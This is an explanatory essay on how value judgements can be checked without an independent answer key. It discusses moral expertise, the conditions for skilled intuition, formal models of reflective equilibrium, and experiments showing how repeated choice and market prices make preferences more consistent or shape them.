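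Although this shows that people can ignore a check, it does not show that value judgements have one. The researchers knew that the 15% were wrong because anyone could look at the photographs and count, but no such count could show that an officer had misranked A and C. So the regress defeats the demand that every source be independently certified, but intuitions about value still have much less support than eyesight does.

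### Partial checks

Scientists rarely have a complete answer key either. According to the philosopher Edouard Machery, people tested Galileo's telescope on towers and other things on earth, but not on the moon's craters and mountains. They had to assume that it worked the same way on both. *Intuition & Calibration* (Weinberg et al., 2012) calls this kind of inference extrapolative calibration. It requires some cases with known answers, and an account of how the instrument works that gives us reason to expect similar accuracy elsewhere. Weinberg and colleagues concluded that philosophers did not yet have a good way to do this for intuitions, but might find one.

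Irikefe thinks philosophers can already test the reliability of some intuitions against known cases. His known cases are everyday judgements, such as that someone is ignorant of a fact or that an act is cruel. He says we use the same abilities to judge philosophers' examples, so those abilities should be reliable when an example describes something that could easily happen. They may fail on stories about teleporters. He adds that experiments ultimately settle whether they are reliable in any particular case.

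In one of Irikefe's examples, Paul Jones rings a hospital to ask about his wife, Mary, and learns that it has a patient of that name. The patient is someone else, but by coincidence his wife is in another hospital. Most philosophers say that Paul does not know his wife is in hospital, and between about 70% and 90% of participants in a study covering 23 countries and 17 languages agreed. Irikefe also describes failures to replicate an earlier finding that people's answers to another case about knowledge depend on which case they read first.

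These results remove some reasons for distrust, since a judgement that changed with the order of the questions would be a poor guide. But a stable and widely shared judgement can still be false. For moral judgements, Irikefe relies on a study by Guy Kahane and colleagues, which found that people who were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several in an imaginary dilemma were also somewhat more lenient about cheating in business (a correlation of 0.25). This is evidence that judgements about imaginary cases are connected with judgements about ordinary ones. However, the study compares value judgements only with each other, so we cannot learn from it whether the lenient people or the strict ones are right.

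Even if people are right about easy cases, it is hard to extrapolate from those to the officer's choice. Suppose one officer thinks preventing a death is worth 50 years of schooling, and another thinks it is worth 30. Both will say that preventing ten deaths is better than preventing five, and that a life matters more than one year of school. But the first officer values programme A at 10 × 50 = 500 school years, more than programme C's 400, while the second values it at 10 × 30 = 300, which is less. Since both officers get every easy case of this sort right, their records on those cases give us no reason to trust one over the other.

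### McGrath's puzzle about moral experts

If we could score value judgements, we would know whose to rely on. The philosopher Sarah McGrath noticed that people seem reluctant to rely on anyone's. In an interview for *Are there moral experts?*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, she describes a driver who turns left because his wife, who has a better sense of direction, tells him to. Nobody finds that odd, but it does seem odd if a man who has looked at all the information about factory farming and sees nothing wrong with eating meat believes his wife when she says it is immoral, and tells people he is a vegetarian because she said so.

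McGrath turned the contrast into a puzzle for realists. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* sets it out in three premises.

1. If realism about morality is correct, some people are moral experts.
2. If some people are moral experts, nothing should seem suspicious about deferring to them.
3. Yet it does seem suspicious to defer to someone on a moral question.

So realism is false. The third premise applies only to what McGrath calls pure moral deference, where the other person is no better informed about the facts and no less biased or tired. If the officer wants to save as many lives as possible and asks a colleague which charity does so most cheaply, she is relying on his knowledge of charities, which is not odd.

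The puzzle also arises for views other than moral realism. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* points out that Christine Korsgaard's constructivism, too, implies that moral questions have answers that do not depend on whom you ask. McGrath does not give up objective answers. In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), she favoured one response to the puzzle without claiming to have solved it, and she told Pierson and Gibert that the oddness of moral deference is compatible with there being moral facts.

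The lack of a scoring system suggests one explanation for this oddness. In an earlier paper, which Sherman (2014) discusses in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, McGrath argued that we cannot identify moral experts because we have no "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy" on who gets things right. Her other reason was that long study has not brought philosophers into agreement. If so, the vegetarian has no grounds for thinking that his wife judges such matters better than he does. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* traces the oddness to deference between equals, and McGrath gives a non-moral example. If two people are looking out of the same window, it would be strange for one to ask the other what the weather is like and take her word for it.

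On this explanation, realism could be true and moral experts could exist. In *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, Cholbi (2018) distinguishes two conditions for being a moral expert. The expert must know much more about right and wrong than most people do, and others must have good reason to trust her advice. The grant officer might meet the first condition without meeting the second. She could be the best living judge of value and still have no track record to show a foundation that it should hire her.

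We can sometimes recognise bad judges without being able to recognise good ones. McGrath came to accept that abolitionists had reason to distrust the moral views of people who profited from the slave trade. Nobody had measured how much money distorts moral judgement, but Sherman notes that financial interests distort many other kinds of judgement, including ones we can check. This is extrapolative calibration on a small scale. The foundation could use it to justify discounting the judgement of an officer whose brother runs programme C, but not to choose between two disinterested officers.

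### The conditions for skilled intuition

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein reached a related conclusion from studies of professional judgement in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Klein had long documented experts whose intuitions were remarkably good, while Kahneman had documented intuitions that went wrong, and they tried to explain why both had found so many examples. They agreed that skilled intuition is a form of recognition. It develops only when the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the person can learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

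Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not say how. They had seen many sick infants, and each time they soon found out whether they had been right. People who pick stocks or make long-term political forecasts do much worse, because the available cues predict very little.

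The grant officer could meet these conditions for part of her job. If she visits programmes before funding them and sees the results within a year, she may learn to tell which ones will deliver what they promise. But no result can show whether she gave the right weight to schooling, so however many grants she makes, she gets no practice, in Kahneman and Klein's sense, at weighing schooling against saving lives. Kahneman and Klein also warn that expertise is usually patchy, and that people who are good at one task often feel equally sure of themselves on a neighbouring one. If she has an excellent record of predicting results, she may come to trust her sense of what matters for that reason alone.

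Feeling sure is a poor guide. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were close to worthless, but the feeling persisted. He and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how consistent the information behind a judgement is, not on how good it is. The officer therefore has reason to be cautious when she removes the cycle from her preferences, because she will probably feel more confident afterwards whichever of the three repairs she chose.

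Some feedback is worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he did not wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease he had predicted. The officer could deceive herself in a milder way. If she funds schools, she will meet grateful pupils every year and never meet the people whom programme A would have saved. Her experience will seem to confirm that schooling was the right choice, but it would also have seemed to confirm programme A if she had chosen that instead.

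### What feedback can correct

People get feedback on their value judgements, though none of it shows whether they were right. It comes mainly from the consequences of their choices, how they feel afterwards, conflicts among their judgements, and other people.

Learning about consequences can correct a preference that rests on a false belief. If a trial shows that programme A prevents four deaths rather than ten, the officer who valued a death prevented at 50 school years should now value A at 200 school years, and prefer C. This changes her ranking without changing her weights. But some consequences show up sooner and more clearly than others. A hospital can count deaths within months, while the benefits of a year at school may take decades to appear and be hard to trace. If she learns only from results she can see, she may drift towards programme A because its results are easier to measure.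 Results also depend partly on luck, so they can mislead her about whether a grant was sensible.

People learn from satisfaction and regret what it is like to live with a choice, and they cannot learn this from any trial. Someone who takes a well-paid job and hates the long hours has learned something about how much free time matters to her. She could even forecast whether she will be satisfied with a choice. If she says there is a 90% chance that she will be glad of it in five years, we can calculate her Brier score then.

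But a good score would show only that she can predict her own feelings. The man choosing between a career in the army and one in the church may admire discipline and find sermons dull after twenty years as a soldier, or feel the reverse after twenty years as a priest. He would then be glad of either choice, so his gladness would not show that he had chosen the better one. Regret has the same weakness, because a person's tastes may have changed since the choice. The officer has a further problem because most of the consequences of her choice fall on other people. She could ask the survivors of programme A how glad they are to be alive, but she could not ask the people who died because she did not fund the programme that would have saved them.

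News of an inconsistency arrives fast and is hard to dispute, but it does not identify the faulty comparison. Suppose that the true ranking is A, B, C. Of the three comparisons in the officer's cycle, only her preference for C over A is then wrong. If she reverses it, she will have all three right. If she reverses either of the others, she will have only one. Picking a repair at random, she can expect to end up with

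(3 + 1 + 1) / 3 ≈ 1.67

correct comparisons, fewer than the two she started with. Had the true ranking been C, B, A, she would have started with one correct comparison, and a random repair would have raised this to 1.33 on average. So blind repair helps only if she was mostly wrong to begin with. To do better, she needs some ability to tell which comparison is at fault, and how people actually respond to such conflicts is a matter for experiment.

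Greater consistency does improve accuracy in some settings. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, 29 clinicians used the results of a personality test to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The researcher then built a statistical model of each clinician that gave the test's scales the weights the clinician typically used, and kept those weights the same for every patient. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. A similar model of the grant officer would remove the effects of tiredness and mood from her rankings. That would help if her usual weights were roughly right, but if they were badly wrong, the model would make the same mistake every time. The researcher could tell that the clinicians' models were better because someone else had already classified the study's 861 patients.

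Agreement with other people can catch errors that are peculiar to one person, such as a forgotten consideration, a personal grudge or a bad night's sleep. How much it is worth depends on how good the other judges are. Suppose that three colleagues judge independently, and each has a 70% chance of ranking two programmes correctly. The majority will then be right

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

of the time, which is better than any of them alone. But if each has only a 30% chance, the majority will be right about 22% of the time, which is worse. The colleagues will agree with one another just as often in both cases, so the officer cannot tell from their agreement which kind of colleagues she has.

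Large majorities may have been wrong about serious matters. Sherman discusses the philosopher David Killoren's suggestion that most people in history found slavery acceptable. Sherman doubts that the evidence establishes this, but anyone who gives every person's moral judgement equal weight would have to take that majority's view seriously. Sherman is also tentatively inclined to think nothing is inherently wrong with human cloning, while a 2014 poll found that a large majority of Americans disagreed. If he gave each of their judgements the same weight as his own, he would have to become highly confident of the opposite view without hearing any new argument.

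A more selective approach is to learn from people whose judgement we already have some reason to respect. *Moral Knowledge* (Phillips, 2020), a review of McGrath's book of the same name, describes McGrath's example of someone who thinks a certain kind of behaviour is seriously wrong, then discovers that a person she considers morally upstanding regularly does it. She might reasonably become less sure that the behaviour is wrong, in which case an ordinary observation has counted as evidence on a moral question. But she could also conclude that the person is less upstanding than she thought, and to decide between these conclusions she has to weigh one of her moral judgements against another.

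## Reflective equilibrium: revising judgements until they fit together

People have no independent standard for checking value judgements, so they mostly test them against other value judgements. The best-known method is reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her judgements and general principles to each other until they agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

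Nelson Goodman proposed the method in the 1950s to explain what justifies the rules of logic. He thought we should amend a rule if it leads to an inference we are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend. John Rawls applied the idea to ethics and named it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and Norman Daniels developed it further. In *Reflective Equilibrium*, Cath (2016) divides the method into three stages.

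1. The person gathers her initial judgements about the subject. They usually concern particular cases but can be general.
2. She looks for principles that would have led her to the same judgements if she had simply applied them.
3. Where judgements and principles conflict, she revises either, going back and forth until they cohere.

At the first stage, Rawls admitted only "considered judgements", which a person makes confidently, when she is reasonably well informed, is not frightened or upset, and has nothing to gain from the answer. This filter can exclude a judgement that might have corrected the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with far-right convictions who feels a faint pull towards equality, which the filter would discard because it is not a confident judgement. *Reflective equilibrium is enough* argues that the method is more plausible without Rawls's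 filter.

### One round with the grant officer

The grant officer starts with her cycle of preferences. She prefers A (preventing deaths among elderly people) to B (restoring sight), B to C (schooling), and C to A. She also believes that age should no more affect whether someone gets help than race should.

She first tries the principle that preventing deaths comes before curing disabilities, which comes before schooling. It fits her first two comparisons but ranks A above C. She remembers that she preferred C because the children have most of their lives ahead of them. That reason counts the patients' age against them, which she has just said she opposes. So she keeps the principle and reverses her comparison of A and C, and her ranking becomes A, B, C.

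She then tries the principle on a new case, where one programme would prevent a single death and another would restore sight to ten thousand people. The principle favours the first programme, and she cannot accept that. This time she keeps her judgement and changes the principle, so that it compares programmes by how many years of healthy life their benefits are worth to people.

- **Programme A:** ten patients would live ten more years each, which makes 100 years.
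- **Programme B:** fifty people would see for another twenty years each. She thinks five years of blindness are as bad as losing one year of life, so this is worth 50 × 20 / 5 = 200 years.
- **Programme C:** she thinks ten years of schooling are worth one year of healthy life, so this is worth 400 / 10 = 40 years.

Her ranking is now B, A, C. But counting years usually favours the young, so the new principle clashes with her belief about age. So far she has sought a narrow reflective equilibrium, which covers only her judgements and the principles that account for them. To reach a wide equilibrium, she must also make these fit her background theories, such as her views on psychology or fairness, and consider rival principles and the arguments for them.

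In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Daniels discusses the argument that a policy favouring the young can treat everyone alike over a whole lifetime, because everyone ages. A policy favouring one race cannot do this, because people do not change race. If this argument convinces the officer, she can give up her belief that age never matters, and her views will fit together again.

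She has now reversed two of her three comparisons, although reversing one would have ended the cycle. She has a reason for each change, which she would not have if she had chosen a comparison to reverse at random. But the result still depends on her exchange rates. If she had valued a year of schooling at 0.3 years of healthy life, programme C would have come to 120 years and moved ahead of A.

Daniels worried that background theories might add nothing. If the officer accepted the argument about ageing only because she wanted to rank B first, it would be her preference for B in another form. He therefore required background theories to have some support independent of the judgements they help justify.

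### A formal model

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, turned the method into rules that a computer can follow. Their model covers narrow equilibrium. It starts with a fixed list of sentences and the logical relations among them. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts, and her theory is a consistent set of principles from the same list. The model scores the two together:

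Z = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

Each part has a maximum of 1.

- **Account** measures how well the theory's consequences match her current commitments. She gets a penalty of 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each consequence of the theory on which she has no view. We add the penalties, divide by the number of sentences (counting a sentence and its negation as one), square the result and subtract it from 1.
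- **Systematicity** rewards theories that imply a lot with few principles. We subtract 1 from the number of principles, divide by the number of sentences the theory implies, square the result and subtract it from 1. A theory with one principle therefore always scores 1.
- **Faithfulness** measures how much of her starting point survives. It works like account, with a penalty of 1 for each initial commitment that she has dropped or reversed, but no penalty for new ones.

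The computer holds her commitments fixed and finds the theory with the highest score, then holds the theory fixed and finds the best commitments. It repeats these steps until neither changes anything. The score never falls, and the process always ends.

We can apply the model to the first step of the officer's round, using four sentences: her first principle and the three comparisons.

| | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z |
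|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her original comparisons, with the principle as her theory | 0.894 | 1 | 1 | 0.963 |
| After she accepts the principle and reverses C over A | 1 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.994 |

She gives up a little faithfulness and gains more in account, so the change raises her overall score in the model. But a principle that implies the ranking B, C, A would also have scored 0.994, because it contradicts only her preference for A over B. The same is true of a principle that implies C, A, B. If each repair of the cycle follows from its own simple principle, the model gives no basis for choosing among them. Beisbart and colleagues found such a tie in one of their examples, where two final positions scored equally well and the computer reached one of them by a random choice.

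The weights are also a choice. Beisbart and colleagues do not defend 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10 as correct, though they found that their examples came out the same with a range of similar weights. They suggest that the right weights might depend on the topic or even be up to the person. Some critics think the method is too conservative, but in the model, how conservative it is depends on the weight given to faithfulness.

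### Whether different starting points converge

If everyone who used the method ended with the same values, we might suspect that something other than their starting points was guiding them. In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) tested whether this happens, using the same model but with a weight of 0.55 for account and 0.35 for systematicity. He generated 13,000 random sets of arguments about seven sentences and, in each, started two imaginary people with different commitments. He counted only full equilibria, where the person's commitments match the theory's consequences exactly and the score is the highest possible for that starting point.

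Of the 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, and 10,440 of these led to only one. So a person who could reach a full equilibrium could usually reach only one. But in the 2,444 pairs where each person had exactly one full equilibrium, only 648 pairs, or 27%, shared it.

Two people who don't fully agree may still hold compatible positions, meaning that someone could accept both without contradiction. Freivogel found that the share of compatible pairs rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. He thinks this happened because the model rewards systematic theories, and there are few of them. If so, the increase is poor evidence that people are approaching the truth about value. Two officers may agree because they both like simple principles, even if the truth is complicated.

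Freivogel also took 30 sets of arguments and tried every possible starting point, 2,186 for each set. Typically, about 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, and these ended in only 22 different positions. The method therefore eliminates most combinations of views. Yet in all 30 sets, each of the seven sentences was accepted in some final position and denied in another. If one of those sentences had been "A is better than C", someone could have reached either answer, depending on where they started.

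His imaginary people never talk to each other, and real people might revise their views on learning that others had reached a different equilibrium. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a different model to study when a community would come to share an equilibrium. They found it surprisingly difficult for the community to settle on a small number of equilibria, even though each member was certain to reach one. All such results need caution, because they may depend on the details of the model. Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested four versions of the original model in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* and found that its behaviour depends crucially on details such as the weights and the number of sentences. They drew no general conclusion about which version performs best.

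### Bad starting points

The oldest objection to reflective equilibrium is that a person who starts with bad values will end with bad values that fit together. Peter Singer argued soon after Rawls's book appeared that our moral judgements often come from prejudice, religious upbringing and unexamined dogma. Richard Brandt wrote that the method seems to be "no more than a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices".

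To state the objection in the formal model, suppose that all the initial judgements of the official who consistently wants people to go blind follow from the single principle that more blindness is better, and that he accepts everything else the principle implies. He scores 1 for account, systematicity and faithfulness, so his total is 1, which is the highest possible and above the 0.994 of the grant officer, who had to change her mind.

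Defenders reply that this is only a narrow equilibrium. *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (Beisbart and Brun, 2024), a survey of the main objections, gives the standard example of the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of losses makes a win more likely. A gambler could adopt a principle that fits all his fallacious inferences. Once he accepts probability theory, he has a reason to reject the principle, and many people have corrected themselves in this way. But the gambler can also test his principle by watching the roulette wheel, whereas the official has no comparable test. The official would learn from accurate theories of medicine and psychology how to blind more people and how much they would suffer, and he may welcome that knowledge.

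Background theories can have more effect on a judgement when they concern where it came from. Singer later argued that people recoil from pushing a man off a footbridge to save five others, but not from diverting a runaway trolley with the same result, because only the first resembles violence that was possible while humans were evolving. He thought this difference had no moral importance and that philosophers should stop relying on such reactions. Defenders of reflective equilibrium answered that anyone convinced by this argument can add it to her background theories and revise her judgement about the footbridge. Singer complained that a method this accommodating is close to empty.

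T. M. Scanlon conceded much of this, but pointed out that under the method we still cannot declare any class of judgements justified, or exclude any, before the process begins. Singer's argument itself depends on the judgement that it does not matter how long ago a way of killing became possible. Most people find it credible, but it is a judgement about value, and someone who disagreed with it could keep her view of the footbridge.

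In 2010 Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath gave a sharper version of the objection. They imagined someone whose considered judgements include the belief that we are sometimes required to kill at random. He is calm, confident and well informed, and he has nothing to gain, so the belief passes Rawls's filter. He then follows the method faultlessly, considering every principle and argument and making each revision it calls for, and still ends up with a belief nobody should hold. They concluded that the method must also require the judgements a person starts with to be reasonable ones to hold. If so, the method leaves open the important question of what makes those judgements reasonable.

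Some defenders of reflective equilibrium compare this man to a scientist so committed to creationism that he reaches absurd conclusions while apparently following scientific procedure. We do not blame science for those conclusions, so the defenders argue that we should not blame reflective equilibrium for this man's. The comparison would be more reassuring if other people could show this man evidence against his values whatever he believed, as they can show the creationist a fossil.

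Beisbart and Brun argue that critics expect too much of reflective equilibrium, because no account of justification can turn arbitrary beliefs into sensible ones. They argue that a belief can be justified for a person, given everything else he has to go on, even if others know it is false. They add that some bad starting points may never lead to an equilibrium. These are fair replies to anyone who thought the method guaranteed good values, but they don't explain how the random killer could discover his mistake.

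### Initial credibility

The most important reply is that coherence only partly justifies a set of judgements. Goodman himself held that some of the judgements must be credible to begin with, and that fitting them together then makes them more credible. Catherine Elgin has developed this view, and Beisbart and Brun adopt it.

A calculation shows how this could work. Suppose that A and C are equally likely to be the better programme, and that two of the officer's judgements bear on the question independently. If each is right 60% of the time and both favour A, then the probability that A is better is

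0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.36 / 0.52 ≈ 69%.

If each colleague is right only half the time, their agreement leaves the probability of A at 50%. If each is right 40% of the time, the probability falls to 31%, so their agreement counts against A. Coherence among one person's judgements likewise helps only if those judgements are better than chance.

On this view, the random killer's coherent beliefs are still unjustified if none of them had any credibility of its own. It is hard to say which judgements have such credibility. Brandt objected that a person's confidence in a value judgement is no reason to think it credible. Beisbart and Brun answer that normal people's sense of what is credible probably matches what is credible reasonably well, and that anyone who thinks we can have justified beliefs has to assume something similar. They leave the question of which kinds of judgement are credible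 to separate theories of perception, memory and intuition.

A theory of that kind for intuitions about value would need the independent check that Cummins said we lack. The defence therefore explains what would make an equilibrium worth trusting, but gives the officer no way to tell whether she can trust hers. Beisbart and Brun also assume that coherence can raise modest credibility to the level justification requires, which they acknowledge someone still has to show.

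### Realist and constructivist readings

Some realists, such as David Brink, think reflective equilibrium can provide evidence of moral facts. On this view, the officer's equilibrium could be entirely wrong, and it is evidence only if her judgements had some initial connection with the truth. Two people who reach conflicting equilibria cannot both be right, but they can both be justified, just as two detectives with different evidence can reasonably suspect different people.

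A realist may also object to the importance the method gives to simplicity. Beisbart and Brun defend the method as a way of justifying a theory that helps us understand a subject, without claiming that everything that counts in a theory's favour leads towards truth. They accept that this can involve trade-offs, so a moral principle may be worth adopting partly because it is easy to apply, even if it is less accurate than one might hope. An officer who wants to know whether A really is better than C has reason to be wary of that trade-off.

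Rawls said that reflective equilibrium could be called a kind of psychology, and that it did not presuppose objective moral truths. A constructivist can treat the equilibrium itself as the standard, so that a preference is correct for a person if it would survive in her wide reflective equilibrium. The method then needs no outside evidence that it leads to the truth. But if the official who wants people to go blind has reached a wide equilibrium, then on this view his preference is correct for him, as Caligula's was.

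The two readings also differ when the officer could reach either of two equilibria from the same starting point, one that ranks A above C and another that ranks C above A. A realist can say that one of them is mistaken, although the officer cannot use the method to find out which. For a constructivist who thinks the officer's equilibrium determines which ranking is correct, there may be no correct ranking of A and C for the officer until she has more commitments.

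## What repeated choice does to preferences

The choices people make before any practice or feedback often conflict with one another. When experimenters ask people the same questions several times, the answers usually become more consistent. Economists and psychologists disagree about why, and under some of their explanations, the later answers reflect what the person wants no better than the first ones did.

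### Discovery, shaping and creation

In 1996 the economist Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people already have well-defined preferences but make errors when a task is unfamiliar. Tufano (2008), in *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, quotes Plott's view that people find out their own wants "through a process of reflection and practice". Humphrey explains that Plott expected the preferences that emerge to fit expected utility theory fairly well. If Plott was right, people's later choices are a better guide to their preferences than their earlier ones.

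Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden put forward a rival, the shaping hypothesis, in 2003. They suggested that people often start with vague preferences and fill them in from whatever cues are at hand, such as market prices, even when a price tells them nothing about how much they will enjoy the good. In its simplest form,

new bid = old bid + θ × (last price − old bid),

where θ is between 0 and 1. If someone bids £1.00, sees a price of £0.60 and has a θ of 0.5, she bids £0.80 next time.

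Some psychologists go further and hold that choosing can itself create a preference. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who is not sure whether she likes a brand of shampoo but remembers buying it before. She infers that she must have had a good reason and buys it again. But she may have bought it the first time because she was in a rush or because it was on offer.

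All three hypotheses can explain why choices become more consistent, so experimenters can't use a rise in consistency to determine which is true. They need to test predictions on which the hypotheses differ.

| Hypothesis | What practice does | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Removes errors from preferences people already had | Randomly assigned groups that practise separately end up with similar average values |
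| Shaping | Pulls vague preferences towards cues | Groups that see different prices drift apart |
| Creation | Turns past choices into likings | People come to favour what they chose before, even if that choice taught them nothing |

### The Allais paradox, with and without feedback

Much of the evidence for discovery comes from the Allais paradox. Savage met one version of it in Paris. Another version, which economists call the common-ratio effect, is easier to repeat many times. Read the Sequences, a collection of essays on rationality, gives these lotteries:

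- **First choice:** $24,000 for certain, or a 33/34 chance of $27,000.
- **Second choice:** a 34% chance of $24,000, or a 33% chance of $27,000.

Many people take the certain money in the first choice and the larger prize in the second. The first preference implies

u(24,000) > (33/34)u(27,000) + (1/34)u(0).

If we multiply both sides by 0.34 and add 0.66u(0), we get

0.34u(24,000) + 0.66u(0) > 0.33u(27,000) + 0.67u(0),

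so anyone with a utility function who takes the certain money should also take the 34% chance of $24,000. The second choice is just the first one mixed with a 66% chance of nothing, and the usual pair of answers therefore violates independence.

Van de Kuilen and Wakker (2006) gave 52 people fifteen rounds of common-ratio choices (raw results in *Data Van de Kuilen & Wakker (2006)*). Half of them saw their lotteries played out as they went along, and the other half could only think about the questions. The following shares of answer pairs violated independence.

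| Group | Rounds 1–5 | Rounds 11–15 |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 47% | 28% |
| Without feedback | 63% | 67% |

The groups were small and differed at the start, so the exact sizes of the changes are somewhat uncertain. But violations clearly fell with feedback and did not fall without it. This is roughly what Plott would predict if people need experience to find out what they want.

The individual records complicate this reading, because almost all of the gain in consistency came with a shift towards risk. Expected utility theory allows a person to take the safer lottery both times or the riskier one both times. In the first round, seven people in the feedback group took the safer lottery both times and seven took the riskier one both times. By the last round, seven still took the safer lottery both times, but thirteen took the riskier one. These people may have discovered that they minded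 risk less than they had thought. Alternatively, the feedback may have changed how they saw the risks. Someone who played the 33/34 gamble fifteen times would have a 64% chance of never losing, and could easily come to ignore the possibility of a loss. Harman (2015) notes that people choose differently when they learn about gambles purely from experience than when they read a description, and other research suggests that experience leads them to give small probabilities too little weight.

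In the group without feedback, six of the 26 members gave the same answers in every one of the last ten rounds, and those answers violated independence each time. These six were perfectly stable by the simplest test, which is whether someone answers the same question the same way. A defender of discovery could say that they had settled into an error because nothing happened to correct it, while a critic of independence could say that their answers reflected what they actually preferred.

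A later experiment with 62 participants examined how people treat probabilities. Many people choose as if small probabilities were larger than they are. Economists describe this with a weighting function w(p), which is a straight line, w(p) = p, for someone who obeys expected utility theory. Weighting functions moved towards this line among participants who saw the result of each choice immediately, but not among those who made repeated choices without seeing results.

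Feedback does not always help. In *The impact of statistical learning on violations of the sure-thing principle*, Nicholls, Romm and Zimper (2015) tested Savage's version of independence, which says that an event should not affect a choice if both options pay the same when it happens. They had 63 students in Johannesburg bet on the colour of balls from an urn with 20 red, 20 yellow and 60 blue balls. The students knew only that there were 100 balls. About half of them saw a ball drawn after every bet, while the rest saw no draws.

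The students who saw the draws learned a good deal about the urn. At the end they estimated on average that 54% of the balls were blue, while the others guessed 36%. But their choices became no more consistent. They violated the sure-thing principle in about 40% of question pairs in the first five rounds and 39% in the last five. Among the students who saw nothing, the rate fell from 26% to 14%. Nicholls and colleagues had expected the opposite and call the finding very puzzling. With about thirty students in each group, the result may not replicate. Still, the experiment is a reminder that people can judge the facts more accurately without their preferences becoming more coherent.

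### Practice without feedback

The largest of these experiments on repetition gave participants no feedback. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, recruited 308 people in Britain and Germany. They arranged seven lotteries, with prizes of up to 24 pounds or euros, into fifteen menus of two, three or four. Each participant saw every menu five times, for a total of 75 decisions, and one decision picked at random determined the payment. Participants could also put off a decision, at a cost of 0.50 if that menu came up for payment.

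The larger menus allowed several tests at once. Someone is an ordinal utility maximiser if a single ranking of the lotteries explains all their choices in a round. An expected utility maximiser must also satisfy independence and other conditions, such as never picking a lottery that is plainly worse.

| Share of participants who | Round 1 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximised ordinal utility | 34% | 57.5% |
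| Maximised expected utility | 24% | 40% |
| Violated transitivity | 25% | 12% |
| Violated the weak axiom | 60% | 31.5% |
| Violated independence | 32% | 25% |

By the last round, participants were also taking 8 seconds per decision, down from 21. Those who became consistent during the experiment did better on a reasoning test than those who stayed inconsistent.

These are large improvements for people who learned nothing new about the lotteries. But most of the improvement came from more people ranking the lotteries consistently. Practice didn't make those rankings any more likely to meet the additional demands of expected utility theory. In round 1, 74 of the 106 people with a consistent ranking also satisfied the theory (70%), and in round 5, 123 of 177 did (69%).

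We also can't tell from the table how people arrived at their rankings. A participant who always took the lottery with the smallest chance of paying nothing, and broke ties by the largest prize, would have passed every test in the experiment. Someone could adopt this rule around the twentieth decision just to finish the rest faster. The faster decisions fit this explanation as well as they fit the idea that participants had learned what they wanted.

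Some of the early inconsistency may have been indifference rather than error. Dohmen and Gerasimou also pooled each person's choices over all five rounds and treated switches between lotteries as possible signs of indifference. On this test, 80 people were consistent throughout, and 46 of them were indifferent between at least two lotteries. Someone who is indifferent can look irrational in an early round, and if she later habitually picks the same lottery, she will seem to have learned.

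Repetition also tended to make choices steadier in other experiments. Spicer and Sanborn (2024) found that people's risky choices became more consistent with repetition, and that question order made no difference. *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?* found that choices became less noisy with experience for some participants but not for others.

The evidence on independence is more divided. Without feedback, violations did not fall in Van de Kuilen and Wakker's experiment and fell only modestly in Dohmen and Gerasimou's. But *The Impact of Learning by Thought on Violations of Independence and Coalescing* reports that violations of independence decreased from earlier to later rounds, as did violations of coalescing, the rule that two separate 10% chances of the same prize are worth the same as one 20% chance. It concludes in favour of expected utility theory together with Plott's hypothesis.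 Practice seems to help people give steady answers, but its effect on independence seems to depend on the task in ways nobody has yet explained.

### When market prices become cues

Markets offer a sharper test of whether repeated choice helps people discover their preferences or shapes them, because experimenters can run many separate markets for the same good. Tufano did this with a drink made of equal parts vinegar and Lucozade, a sweet energy drink. It had no familiar price, and participants had to drink it on the spot, so nobody could buy it to resell. Two hundred students first drank a small sample. They then joined one of 32 markets, each with five or seven people, and stated how much they would need to be paid to drink a 60 ml portion. The middle figure became the price, and everyone who had asked for less drank the mixture and was paid that price. Each market repeated this six times.

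Tufano assigned students to markets at random, so the average distaste for vinegar should have been about the same in each. Yet the average amounts people asked for drifted apart between markets, which should not have happened if repetition only removed errors. Differences between markets accounted for 17% of the variation in the first period, no more than chance would produce, and 57% by the sixth. Meanwhile, the variation within markets fell by more than half.

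Each of the 32 groups converged on its own price for the drink, which depended largely on who happened to be in the room. To an observer in only one room, that price would have looked like a common value. The differences between groups are strong evidence for shaping, at least for an unfamiliar good whose value to a person is hard to put in money.

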